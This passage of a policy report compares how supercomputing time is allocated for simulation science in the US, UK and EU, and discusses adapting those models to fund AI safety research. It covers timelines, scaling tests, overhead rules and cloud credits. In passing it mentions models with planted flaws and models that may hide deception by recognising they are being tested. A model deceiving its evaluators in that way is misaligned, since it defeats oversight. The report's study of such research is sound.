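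Federal rules prohibit using these machines for research that involves personally identifiable information, classified information or information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The weapons restriction would exclude some tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models.

### ALCC and directors' discretionary time

Two other programmes share the 40 per cent of hours on the leadership machines that INCITE does not allocate. About 30 per cent goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which DOE's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) runs. INCITE does not require research to serve DOE's mission, whereas ALCC is for work that interests the department. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* emphasises risky projects with large potential benefits that relate directly to DOE's mission, respond to national emergencies or bring new people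 into leadership computing. Universities, companies and government agencies can apply even if they have no DOE funding.

Through the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), the government can steer some computing time towards its priorities without overruling INCITE's scientific panels. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) puts ALCC's share at between 10 and 30 per cent of each machine. In the 2025 round, the Department of Energy (2025) awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, an average of about 680,000 each. The programme also covers Perlmutter, a machine at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley.

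The ALCC year runs from July to June, starting six months after INCITE's. Proposals for the 2026–27 cycle were due on 26 January, about two months after INCITE's decisions, so a team that INCITE had turned down in November could revise its plan and apply to ALCC. ALCC also handles unused time more mechanically than INCITE. Under DOE Office of Science guidance, projects that do not use their hours in good time may have their allocations cut mid-cycle. Without such a rule, teams tend to leave their hours until the last months, when demand for the machine peaks. Rigid cuts would be harsh on a team whose code needs six months of repair before its first large run.

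The facilities' directors control the last 10 per cent and accept applications all year. They use it for their own strategic projects and for small awards, up to thousands of node-hours, that let newcomers move their code to the machine and measure how it performs. Without these awards, new groups would have trouble producing the benchmark data that INCITE requires. INCITE advises them to apply for this discretionary time at least two months before its own call closes. If a public body copied only INCITE's annual competition, groups already using the machine would win most of the computing time.

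### The problem of applying twice

These computing hours do not cover salaries. INCITE requires applicants to show that all the other resources for the project are committed when they apply, and those who cannot are ineligible. Berrill and colleagues advise applicants to ask whether their people are ready to do the work, and count a team still waiting to hire a postdoctoral researcher as not ready.

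This can waste much of a grant. For example, a university group whose three-year grant is announced and starts on 1 July 2026 would miss that year's INCITE deadline by two weeks. If later calls keep to the same dates, the group would apply in June 2027, get its answer in November and start computing in February 2028, 19 months into the 36-month grant. ALCC would be quicker, with an application in January 2027 and hours from July, but a third of the grant would still have passed. Meanwhile, the group could use discretionary time to work on its code. That would be useful for some months, but after that the group would mostly be spending grant money while it waited.

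A group that applies separately for a grant and for computing hours may win only one of them. For example, with a one-in-four chance of a grant and INCITE's 46 per cent chance of hours, a group would get both about 12 per cent of the time if the decisions were independent. The true figure would be higher because panels tend to favour the same strong groups. Two sets of experts assess the same science, though, and the second can undo the decision of the first. A group that gets only half the hours it requested still has a full team to pay.

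Applying to several allocation programmes at once would improve a project's chance of getting computing time, but INCITE strongly discourages it because of the burden on reviewers. The 2026 round had 109 reviewers and 142 proposals. At three readings per proposal, each reviewer would read about four, in addition to attending panel meetings. Discouraging simultaneous applications limits this work, but it can delay research because applicants must wait for one programme's decision before trying another.

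INCITE's eligibility rule helps the facility, since few hours go to teams without staff to use them, but it does not help a group that has a good idea and neither a grant nor a machine. NERSC ties computer time to funding more closely. According to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*, DOE programme managers award 80 per cent of its computer time, mostly to teams that the Office of Science already funds. One official can therefore make sure that a team has both salaries and hours. Researchers with other funding may apply if their work interests the office, but they depend much more on an official's view of what is relevant than they would in an open competition.

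Other funders have removed the second scientific review. In the US National Science Foundation's allocation system, reviewers have long concentrated on the computing plan when a project already holds a peer-reviewed grant. British research councils let applicants request time on the national supercomputer in an ordinary grant proposal, with a technical assessment from the machine's staff, so a single decision covers the funding and the computing time. This is probably the simplest remedy for a funder setting up a new programme, provided it controls some computing time or has an agreement with an organisation that does.

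### SciDAC and the cost of expertise

A research group with funding and computing time may still lack the skills to use a large machine. A fusion physicist knows which equations describe a plasma, but the physicist's code may run well on 100 nodes and very slowly on 2,000, because the processors spend their time waiting for each other. Fixing it may take a mathematician to find a method that needs less communication and a computer scientist to reorganise how the data moves, and few physics departments employ either.

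The US Department of Energy's Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing programme (SciDAC) has paid for research collaborations since 2001. Its partnerships are research teams in a field such as fusion or materials science that include mathematicians and computer scientists. Its institutes are larger groups of specialists who develop methods and software that many partnerships can use.

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing* (Shea, January 2026) reported $78.8 million for three institutes and $47.6 million for five partnerships in basic energy sciences, or about $9.5 million per partnership. In 2020 the Department of Energy planned to spend $57.5 million over five years on two institutes, with $11.5 million coming from that year's budget and the rest depending on Congress. Partnerships in some fields can be larger. NJIT's *Scientific Discovery Through Advanced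 Computing (SCiDAC)* lists a fusion call with $120 million in total and up to $12 million per award. The 2017 round gave institutes and partnerships three to five years of funding, according to Berkeley Lab.

The institutes spread their money across many institutions. FASTMath, which works on mathematical methods, has ten members, six of them national laboratories, according to the DOE Office of Science. RAPIDS covers computer science and data, and LEADS applies machine learning to scientific problems. LEADS is newer than the other two, which were the only institutes in the 2020 round. RAPIDS already had AI in its title then.

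DOE uses the rules of its funding calls to make the science and computing sides work together. In 2011, the DOE Office of Science required fusion partnerships to work with at least one SciDAC institute. It also expected, but did not strictly require, each partnership to draw money from both the fusion and computing offices. The cover of the DOE Office of Science's *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC)* (2025) also names two offices, one for basic energy sciences and one for computing. Joint funding gives each office a reason to care about the other's part of the work. If the fusion office paid for everything, it might consider the mathematicians nonessential and cut their funding first.

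It is hard to say how much SciDAC has achieved. Shea, who writes for the Office of Science, credits its teams with simulations of dark matter and fusion plasmas that no single group could have produced. This is plausible, but there is no comparison with similar projects that lacked mathematicians. A SciDAC partnership award also does not guarantee computing hours, which teams usually get from NERSC, ALCC or INCITE.

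### The weapons laboratories and their university centres

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and has since relied on simulation and smaller experiments to judge whether its ageing warheads still work. The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme (ASC), which dates from the mid-1990s, supports this work at the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories and costs roughly $800 million a year. One budget covers the machines, codes, physical models, staff and checking of simulations against experiments, so a weapons code team does not have to compete separately for salaries and computing time.

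A unified budget suits a permanent task with a single customer, because the laboratories can keep a code team together for decades and choose the next machine to suit the team's codes. It also gives outsiders little say in what the programme studies, and the secrecy of the work limits who can check it. Despite the programme's generous funding, a National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that it could not continue as before after the exascale machines, because the market for computer chips was no longer centred on the needs of simulation.

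ASC funds university centres through the Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program (PSAAP). Each centre works on an unclassified problem that combines many kinds of physics, such as the flow and combustion inside a hypersonic engine, and tries to predict the result of an experiment. It must then compare the prediction with the measurement and estimate the prediction's uncertainty. The first five centres, chosen in 2008, received about $17 million each over five years. A third round in 2020 supported nine centres of different sizes.

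Unlike INCITE, PSAAP combines salaries for a centre's researchers and students with access to the laboratories' unclassified machines. The sponsor also supervises centres closely. Laboratory staff review each centre every year, and its doctoral students spend at least ten weeks working at one of the laboratories. Many of these students later take jobs there, which is one of the government's reasons for funding the programme. A centre that wanted to show that the laboratories' methods were wrong would have to ask the same laboratories for its next year of funding. This conflict would be even more serious in safety research on a sponsor's own systems.

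### Giving a field its own block of hours

Some research communities receive computing hours in bulk and divide them up themselves. The best-known American example is USQCD, a collaboration of most of the country's lattice physicists, who calculate how quarks bind together by modelling space and time as a grid of points. These calculations need enormous amounts of computing, and DOE's offices for particle and nuclear physics have paid for dedicated machines at Brookhaven, Fermilab and Jefferson Lab. The 2010–2014 hardware project cost about $18 million, slightly more than a single PSAAP centre.

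A committee of USQCD's own scientists issues an annual call for proposals and recommends how to divide the computing hours. Large requests must serve the whole collaboration's goals, while smaller ones can explore a new idea. A group that only wants to test its code can get a little time without waiting for the call. The basic data are large sets of simulated configurations of the quark and gluon fields. Because these take so long to produce, it makes sense for one group to generate them and many others to analyse them, and the committee can make sharing a condition of the largest awards. With separate allocations, ten groups might each have used their hours to generate much the same data.

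DOE reviews the whole project, including how well the machines run and the science done on them, but it does not judge each member's request. The collaboration has also used SciDAC money to write shared software for successive generations of machines. Lattice physicists still compete nationally for their largest runs. For 2026, INCITE awarded 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier to a team of 16 lattice physicists from ten institutions who had submitted a single proposal.

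Britain uses a similar arrangement. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funds High-End Computing Consortia in areas such as materials chemistry, turbulence, plasma physics and biomolecular simulation. Each receives a block of time on ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, and a grant that typically pays for coordination and software development over about four years. Members apply to their consortium for time, so a doctoral student who needs a modest number of hours does not have to write a national proposal. The consortium can decide in weeks because its panel already knows the codes and most of the applicants.

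Letting a field allocate its own computing time has predictable weaknesses. Panel members divide time among colleagues who will later judge their own requests, and the easiest way to avoid conflict is to give everyone a little. A new subject has no consortium, so its researchers must either persuade an existing one to admit them or use the open calls. A consortium's block of time also depends on the machine, so a four-year grant is of little use during a gap between computers. In August 2024 the British government dropped a plan to spend £800 million on an exascale successor in Edinburgh, and in June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a new national machine there.

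### From PRACE to EuroHPC

Few European countries can afford a leading supercomputer alone. From 2010 the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) let researchers from any member country apply for time on machines that a few members owned. France, Germany, Italy and Spain each promised computing worth €100 million over about five years. PRACE called for proposals twice a year. Proposals went through a technical assessment and a single European scientific review, and most awards lasted one year. A separate preparatory scheme offered small amounts of time for testing and improving code.

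The arrangement gave a scientist in Portugal or Finland the same chance of getting computing time as one in Germany. It also relied on four governments to pay for machines that researchers from about twenty other countries could use. This spending became harder to justify at home once the initial commitments ran out, and the members did not start a second phase until 2017.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the European Union and participating countries set up in 2018, puts European money into the machines. The Union pays part of the cost and receives a share of the computing hours in return, up to half on the largest systems. The host country and its partners keep the rest for their own researchers. EuroHPC allocates the Union's share through calls for applications. A project that needs a large part of a machine goes through full scientific review and normally gets access for a year,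 while applicants for benchmarking or code development go through a much lighter check and get a few months.

EuroHPC has largely solved the problem of who pays for the machines, with about €7 billion planned for 2021 to 2027. Its awards of computing time do not cover salaries, so a research group must fund those through a national funder or another European programme. Having to apply twice is arguably a worse problem than in the United States, because the two decisions may be made in different countries.

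### Who pays for the software

Simulation codes often outlive several machines. A code that a doctoral student started in 1995 may now contain a million lines and support hundreds of papers a year, yet no grant pays for its maintenance. Funders prefer new science, and reviewers seldom reward a team for removing bugs. This causes serious trouble whenever the hardware changes. Frontier uses AMD's GPUs and Aurora uses Intel's, so code written for Nvidia's must be converted to run on either. An allocation programme can only require that someone has already done this work. INCITE does not accept a CPU version as proof of readiness, and Berrill and colleagues note that readiness reviewers favour teams that include the application's developers.

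SciDAC has tried to offer software maintenance as a service. SciDAC's *Capabilities*, updated in August 2026, describes how RAPIDS helps teams set up tests that run automatically whenever someone changes the code, measure how much of the code those tests cover, and follow common security standards. RAPIDS also develops measures of a package's impact, quality and sustainability. These could help developers argue for funding, since funders would have more than papers to consider.

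Europe funded Centres of Excellence, which adapt important codes in fields such as climate and materials science to new machines. The largest American effort was the Exascale Computing Project, which spent about $1.8 billion between 2016 and 2024 on preparing applications and shared software for Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan. It delivered working codes at the same time as the hardware, which had rarely happened with earlier generations of machines. But the software needed permanent upkeep and the project's funding was temporary, so its software teams had to look for new support as it wound down. DOE now funds several organisations to maintain the software, on budgets far below the project's.

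## What carries over from simulation science and what does not

AI safety researchers, like simulation scientists, need machines that cost too much for any one group. A funder could reuse some of INCITE's rules for AI safety research, but probably not all of them. In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation brought together AI researchers and specialists in shared research computing to discuss what AI research needs. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports the participants' view that AI research needs its own approach to shared machines. Many of them were hoping for more resources, which may have influenced that view, and they were discussing AI research in general rather than safety research. Their account of how AI researchers work is still detailed enough to show which parts of the simulation model fit.

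### Who owns the machines and the models

In simulation science, governments bought the largest computers, and nobody owned the things being studied. An astrophysicist with a grant, working code and hours on Frontier could start studying stars. In AI, companies own both the largest machines and the most capable models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends about half a billion dollars, the price of a leading public supercomputer, in less than five days.

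Safety researchers can do a lot without the largest machine, but they need models worth studying. With time on a public computer, they can run any model they can download. Since January 2026, open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability into one score (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). That lag is short enough to weaken the ownership objection for research on general problems, because a behaviour that depends on a model's overall ability will probably appear in a downloadable model before long. The objection remains strong for questions about a particular product, such as whether a company's own safety training left a hidden flaw in a closed model.

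Limited access already affects which questions academics ask. Gil and Jha report that work that needs only a company's interface, such as new ways of prompting a model, dominates the academic literature because most researchers lack the computing for anything deeper. Some professors spend a day a week or more at a company, where they can use its models and machines but often cannot publish what they do.

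A funder should therefore negotiate access to models before it allocates computing time, and put both in the same award. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has done something similar in its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Successful applicants get computing time at the national laboratories together with AI models and software from industry partners, according to the DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Scientists who use a model as a tool mainly need its answers. A safety funder would have to negotiate for more, including the right to publish results the company dislikes. If it cannot get those terms, it should limit the call to open-weight models and say so at the start.

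### A yearly call and a seven-week lead

INCITE's calendar suits a code that physicists have used for twenty years, because the equations for an atomic nucleus do not change between June and February. Language models change much faster. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that the top place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, by Epoch's count, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change four or five times while INCITE applicants waited for their computing hours, and about seven more times in their first year of using them.

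That count makes progress look faster than it is, because some changes of leader are very small. In Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scores only 1.3 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released three weeks earlier, and the uncertainty range for each score is more than nine points wide. The trend is a better guide. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by nearly 9 points between INCITE's deadline and the first day of computing. Edwards and Emberson describe a gap of 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a team that planned its project around the best model available in June would start work with a clearly outdated one.

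An eight-month wait does little harm to a group studying how a flaw develops in a small model that it trains itself. But a group testing whether a company's safeguard stops agents from deleting files may find that the company has replaced both the safeguard and the model by then. For tests of company systems, a funder should accept applications all year and decide within weeks. It can still hold an annual competition for large awards. In that case it should let teams choose their models when the computing starts and treat a later switch as routine. Refusing a renewal because the scope has changed, as INCITE sometimes does, is reasonable for a reactor simulation but could penalise a safety team for keeping its work up to date.

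Gil and Jha also suggest approving a research theme, or a laboratory for a set period, instead of each project. AI researchers publish mainly in short conference papers, and they often start several small experiments before finding one worth expanding. If every experiment needs its own application, the review may take longer than the work. Applicants must also predict results that depend on experiments they have not yet run, which puts exploratory projects at a disadvantage. But under a theme award, a well-known group can use its computing hours on anything loosely related to safety. The funder would need regular reports of what the group ran, and the power to stop the award.

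Conference deadlines cause another problem, because many groups want the machine in the same weeks. A queue that is fair over the whole year may still leave them waiting too long before a deadline. Some groups that share machines already give priority to whoever has the next deadline. A public facility could do the same for small jobs, but it would be a mistake to build a safety programme around conference dates, because a regulator can use a good result even if it wasn't ready in time for a conference.

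### Different jobs on the machine

A climate simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each processor a share of them. After every time step, the processors exchange values at the edges of their blocks, so a slow connection anywhere can hold up the whole run. Specialists call such a job tightly coupled. A run may last for days, and rounding errors can build up over its many steps, so scientists have usually used 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits.

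Neural networks can be trained with much less precise arithmetic than simulations need, usually 16 bits or fewer. An H100 can do roughly 15 times as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 64. The best-known ranking of supercomputers orders them by 64-bit speed, so a funder that relies on it may choose the wrong machine for AI. The funder should time a typical training run and a typical inference job on each machine.

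Most AI jobs are also much smaller than simulation jobs. Gil and Jha say training a large model from scratch takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs. The thousands of researchers who fine-tune or query existing models typically need four to eight H100s. They often work interactively and may leave much of that capacity unused. INCITE usually expects a production run to fill a fifth of Frontier, which is enough for nearly a thousand eight-GPU jobs. Overhead is a large part of the work for these small jobs, because getting approval and setting up the software can take as long for 500 GPU-hours as for 500,000.

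Agent tests are the hardest to fit into the way supercomputers are usually run. A simulation job waits in a queue, runs, and stops at a fixed time limit. In an agent test, the model has to stay loaded for days and answer whenever an agent calls it. A facility that applies its normal limits will stop the model partway through the test, and its monitoring will show GPUs that look idle much of the time. The remedy is to set aside part of the machine for models that run continuously. One shared copy of each popular open-weight model can then serve every group that needs only its answers. Researchers who alter a model's internal activity will still need their own copy.

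Simulation facilities prefer stable software and upgrade it slowly. AI researchers want the latest versions, and some need to change the inference software as part of the experiment. According to Gil and Jha, providers typically install versions that users cannot customise. Providers can solve much of this by letting researchers bring their own software in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

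Most AI software runs on Nvidia's GPUs, and Gil and Jha wrote in 2024 that moving a model to different hardware is hard in practice. Software for other makers' chips has improved since then, but a funder that offers small safety groups time on Frontier or Aurora, which don't use Nvidia GPUs, should still budget for someone to help those groups move their code.

### Why scaling tests reject good projects

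The usual scaling test in a readiness review compares the GPU-hours that the same job takes at two sizes:

efficiency = GPU-hours on the smaller number of GPUs ÷ GPU-hours on the larger number

A project can use a large machine efficiently even if each of its runs scales badly. Suppose a safety team can fine-tune a model in 10 hours on 8 GPUs or in 8 hours on 16. Doubling the GPUs raises the compute used from 80 GPU-hours to 128, an efficiency of about 63 per cent. The team has no reason to use 16 GPUs per run, because it wants 40 versions of the model, each with a different planted flaw, and can train them all at once on 320 GPUs. This takes 3,200 GPU-hours, the same as training them one after another on 8 GPUs.

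Simulation scientists also test weak scaling by enlarging the problem along with the machine and checking that the run time stays the same. One team in INCITE's 2026 round, which studies shock waves around hypersonic vehicles, reported nearly perfect weak scaling up to 512 Aurora nodes, an achievement for a tightly coupled code. A safety project made up of separate runs would pass this test easily, but reviewers would learn very little from the result, because runs that never communicate can hardly slow each other down.

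INCITE has good reason to keep small jobs off Frontier. The agent evaluation on open-weight models described earlier would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, and 64 GPUs could finish it in less than five days. Reserving a fifth of Frontier for it would be wasteful. But applying the same threshold would be a mistake in a programme where many of the best projects are about this size. Reviewers would reject good research for being small, and applicants would learn to make their experiments larger than necessary.

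A safety programme still needs to check that teams can use their hours well, but the check should depend on the work:

| Project | What a pilot should measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | Tokens per second per GPU, at the size the team will really use | A speed far below the one in the application |
| Agent evaluation | Completed runs per GPU-hour | Crashes or endless loops that use much of the time |
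| Interpretability | Memory and storage for the model and its recorded activity | Far more recorded data than the team can analyse |

### Checking the answer

Physicists can often check a simulation against experiment. In INCITE's 2026 round, lattice physicists calculate quantities such as the magnetic strength of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Other physicists have measured that strength very precisely, and everyone agrees on the measured value, though a disagreement between it and the calculation could mean either an error or an undiscovered process. Another team simulates how tungsten breaks inside a fusion reactor, in coordination with mechanical tests of real samples. Some simulations can't be checked this way. The weapons laboratories are not allowed to explode a warhead to test a prediction, and INCITE also supports nuclear calculations for cases where direct experiment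 is impossible.

AI safety researchers can observe an open-weight model far more completely than an astronomer can observe a star, because they can record every number inside it and run it again. But they don't agree on what to measure. If a test finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest, the test may be weak, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Tests of ability are easier to define, but Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. A team with a three-year award could therefore promise to improve a score on a benchmark that is no longer used when the award ends.

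Planting flaws in models can partly substitute for experiment. One team hides flaws in some of a set of models, and another tries to work out which models have them, so anyone can count the correct answers. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. A high score is therefore good evidence that the second team can find the kind of flaw that was planted, but much weaker evidence that it can find other kinds.

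Physics projects often have an accepted standard of success, but a safety funder has to ask applicants for one. Before they receive any computing hours, applicants should state what result would make them abandon their claim. Their milestones should be completed tests, whatever the outcome. The funder should also reserve some hours for a separate team to try to overturn any result that others will rely on. In the training experiment described earlier, repeating one flawed run and one clean run would take 17,500 GPU-hours, a quarter of the project's estimate. The second team would also need the original models, data and software. Gil and Jha report that academics often cannot reproduce large AI studies because they lack these.

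### The competition for engineers

For many years, specialists in running programs across thousands of processors had few employers to choose from besides national laboratories and supercomputer centres. AI companies now own larger clusters, want similar skills, and pay more than public salary scales allow. Many universities rely on doctoral students instead. Gil and Jha describe students who handle hardware failures and software upgrades on their group's machines, work that researchers in industry leave to others. Grant budgets don't show the students' labour as a cost, but it delays the research and teaches them little.

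A funder cannot outbid AI companies for engineers, so it should plan for engineers to leave. It can employ them centrally, in posts that outlast individual grants, so that several people know each system. It can also offer public service and freedom to publish, which some engineers value. Gil and Jha call for careers in research software that let people move between universities, government and industry, and for fellowships that bring company staff temporarily into public research. Engineers on loan from AI companies would bring useful experience to a safety programme, but they should have no say in projects that test their employer's models. Using standard software on common chips would reduce the number of engineers the programme needs.

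### Practices worth copying

Tiered awards carry over well because safety projects differ so much in size. Allen and Taufer describe ACCESS, the National Science Foundation's system for sharing research computers, which approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. It has served more than 2,000 institutions. A safety programme should probably give its lower tiers a larger share of computing hours than the leadership facilities do. Those facilities treat small awards largely as preparation for bigger ones, but for many safety groups a small award is enough for the whole study.

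A discretionary reserve would also be more useful in AI safety than in simulation. Besides helping new teams prepare their code, it could support urgent work when a company releases an important model or someone discovers a serious failure. On a machine with 5,000 GPUs, a 10 per cent reserve could complete the 7,000 GPU-hour agent evaluation in 14 hours.

SciDAC's institutes, which employ specialists to write software for many research teams, are another good example to follow. Safety groups need much the same tools to record a model's internal activity and run agents in isolation, and it is wasteful for each group to build its own. These tools will become outdated faster than a library for solving equations, because companies keep releasing models with new designs. A safety institute should therefore expect to spend much of its money on maintenance from the first year.

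Community-run allocation can encourage data sharing, which suits AI safety especially well. Among the lattice physicists of USQCD, one group produces basic data that take a lot of computing, and many groups then analyse them. AI safety researchers could likewise share models with planted flaws and the copies saved during their training. If five groups each repeated the six full runs of the training experiment, they would use 262,500 GPU-hours, while doing the runs once and sharing the results would use 52,500. A committee of researchers could make sharing a condition of large awards, with exceptions for models that are dangerous to release.

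A committee that allocates computing hours would be harder to run in AI safety than in lattice physics. Safety researchers disagree about which risks matter and whether experiments on current models are useful. If members of one school of thought control the hours, they may in good faith reject everyone else's work. The funder should rotate the members and keep part of the machine outside the committee's control.

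### How sharp the contrast really is

Some of these differences are shrinking. INCITE's largest AI project in the 2026 round, AuroraGPT, received 3 million node-hours on Aurora, nearly four times the median award on that machine. Its team is building models for science with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, and plans to train them to follow instructions. Another INCITE team has trained medical language models with 1.6 billion and 13.6 billion parameters and now plans one with 100 billion. A simulation programme can evidently select and support AI research. But national laboratory scientists lead both projects, and both involve the large training runs that INCITE prefers, so the projects are poor evidence of how a university group running hundreds of eight-GPU experiments would fare.

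Simulation codes are also less settled than the contrast implies. One INCITE fusion team now combines a plasma code with a machine-learning model that replaces part of the calculation. Another team uses AI to adjust its simulation of hot underground rock while it runs. Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, says it is leading ten Genesis Mission projects that apply AI to fusion, Earth systems and other fields. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues, 2025) calls for funding at several scales so that researchers in these fields can respond to the disruption AI is causing. Faster decisions and flexible awards would therefore help many physicists too.

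The Genesis Mission also shows that a large science agency can move quickly. The Department of Energy (DOE) opened the $293 million call on 17 March 2026 (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). Phase I offered $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II offered $6 million to $15 million over three years. Phase I applications and Phase II letters of intent were due on 28 April, six weeks after the call opened, and full Phase II applications were due on 19 May. DOE announced 278 selected projects on 22 July, about four months after opening the call, though it still had to negotiate the awards. INCITE takes longer than that to make decisions after its application deadline, so its slow calendar is partly a choice rather than an unavoidable result of sharing large machines.

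In October, the Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, and six Phase I projects. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. The Genesis Mission funds AI mainly as a tool for science and engineering, so it is a precedent for how to run a call for safety research proposals, but not for what to fund.

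Allen and Taufer warn that such short deadlines may favour institutions with established teams and enough administrative staff to respond. The Department of Energy also let each institution lead only one application per focus area, so universities had to choose among their own researchers before applying. Washington State University set an internal deadline of 24 March, a week after the call opened, according to its *DOE Genesis Mission* page. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects selected in July, but the short deadline may have shut out those that were less prepared.

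The call attracted more than 5,000 applications, according to UT Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding*, so fewer than 6 per cent succeeded in July. If each application took one person two weeks, together they took about 200 years of working time.

Short first awards create a similar rush. NJIT's *The Genesis Mission* gives 17 December 2026 as the deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II, less than five months after the July announcement. Teams therefore have to apply when their nine-month projects are barely half done, and the teams with the best early results will not always have the best ideas.

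DOE decided quickly, but researchers still had to wait for it to open a call. A team that had a good idea in May was too late for Phase I and would probably have to wait for the next year's competition. A safety funder can avoid both the wait and the rush to apply by keeping its call open all year and promising a decision within a fixed number of weeks.

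## Choosing between cash, cloud credits and machine time

A funder can give a chosen project cash to rent or buy processors, credit with a cloud or model provider, or hours on a machine that the funder controls. A fast funding decision helps little if the group then waits months for a server, or has nobody to use the machine time it receives.

### What the researcher receives

Cash is the most flexible form of funding. A group can hire an engineer if its code is the problem, rent GPUs only in the months it needs them, and switch providers when prices change. But the group has to do its own purchasing. Renting can start within days if a provider has GPUs free, while buying a server may take months, including tendering, delivery and installation.

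A group with cloud credits can often start within days and doesn't have to handle invoices. But credits don't reserve chips. Cloud companies limit how many GPUs a new account may use, and the most popular GPUs sell out. Credits also usually expire, and the group can spend them only at the provider's own prices. $100,000 in credits would buy about 16,750 GPU-hours at $5.97 an hour, Amazon's rate for prepaid H100 time, while the same sum in cash would buy about 28,600 at $3.50 an hour. A funder comparing an offer of credits with a cash grant should therefore convert both into GPU-hours.

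Machine time costs the group nothing, and small awards can start within weeks, though INCITE applicants wait more than seven months. The group still has to move its code to the machine and find money for salaries elsewhere, often through a separate application.

The three forms also divide price risk differently. Cash and credits are sums of money, so they buy less computing when prices rise and more when prices fall. An award in hours puts that risk on the facility or the donor. According to The Hans India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backs Seattle lab with 7 million GPU hours*, the Huang Foundation counted its gift to a protein design institute in GPU-hours. At $3.50 each, 7 million hours cost $24.5 million. If the foundation had promised that sum instead and prices had then risen by a quarter, the institute could have bought only 5.6 million hours. A promise in hours should also name the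 chip, because an hour on a B200 can do about twice as much work as an hour on an H100.

| | Cash | Cloud or model credits | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher receives | Money for staff, rented GPUs or equipment | Prepaid use of one provider's services | A set number of hours on a particular machine |
| Who bears the price risk | The research group | The research group, at one provider's prices | The facility or donor |
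| How fast work can start | Days for rented GPUs, months for a server | Days, if the provider has chips free | Weeks for small awards, over half a year for some large ones |
| University overhead in the US | Usually charged on cloud services but not on equipment | Usually none | Usually none |
| What stays unpaid | Little, if the budget was right | Salaries | Salaries, commercial models and often the work of moving code |

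### How US overhead rules favour buying

A university has costs that no single project causes, such as buildings, electricity and accounts staff. American universities recover part of them by adding a percentage to the direct costs of a federal grant. The government negotiates the rate with each university, and it is commonly between 50 and 60 per cent for large research universities. An organisation without a negotiated rate can charge up to 15 per cent.

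The percentage applies only to some costs. Under the Uniform Guidance, the main federal rules on grant spending, which the government last revised substantially in October 2024, universities charge no overhead on equipment. Equipment means an item that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or less if the university's own accounts use a lower threshold. A GPU server easily qualifies. Cloud computing usually doesn't, because universities treat it as an ordinary purchased service. The rules also exempt "rental costs", but universities generally take this to mean rent for buildings.

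At an overhead rate of 55 per cent, $100,000 of cloud computing therefore costs a grant $155,000, while a $100,000 server costs it $100,000. This difference can make buying cheaper than renting. Suppose a group needs eight H100s for two years and will keep them busy 40 per cent of the time. Renting them only when needed, at $3.50 per GPU-hour, costs $196,000, which is less than the $300,000 a suitable server might cost. But once the university adds overhead, the rented GPUs cost the grant $304,000, so the group has a reason to buy.

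The extra $108,000 goes to the university and helps pay for real services, so it isn't all wasted. But the rule adds the most overhead to the option that uses the fewest of those services. A server in the university's basement needs space, cooling and someone to repair it, yet buying one brings in no overhead to cover these. A machine that sits idle 60 per cent of the time is also a poor use of public money when other groups are short of GPUs.

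Lower overhead rates weaken the bias. At 15 per cent, renting in the example would cost $226,000 and remain the cheaper choice. Several US agencies tried to impose a 15 per cent cap in 2025, but federal courts blocked them. A cap would be a crude remedy because it would also cut overhead funding for all other research.

A funder can deal with the problem more directly by keeping cloud costs out of the university's budget, so that the university adds no overhead. The US National Science Foundation set up CloudBank to do this for grant holders who use commercial clouds. Some universities have themselves reduced or waived overhead on cloud services. British research councils avoid this particular bias because universities calculate most of their overheads from the time researchers spend on a project, regardless of how the group gets its GPUs.

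American grant holders usually need approval before they buy expensive equipment, which slows purchases. But they can keep using a server after the grant ends, and they cannot charge the grant for cloud computing they use after that date. A group that expects a gap between grants may therefore buy a server just so it can keep working during the gap.

### Paying for commercial models

Grants often don't cover the cost of using commercial models, even when researchers want to study those models. One reason is that grant rules treat general office software as overhead, and an administrator may classify a model subscription the same way. The applicant then has to explain that, for example, 36,000 agent runs are an experiment rather than office use.

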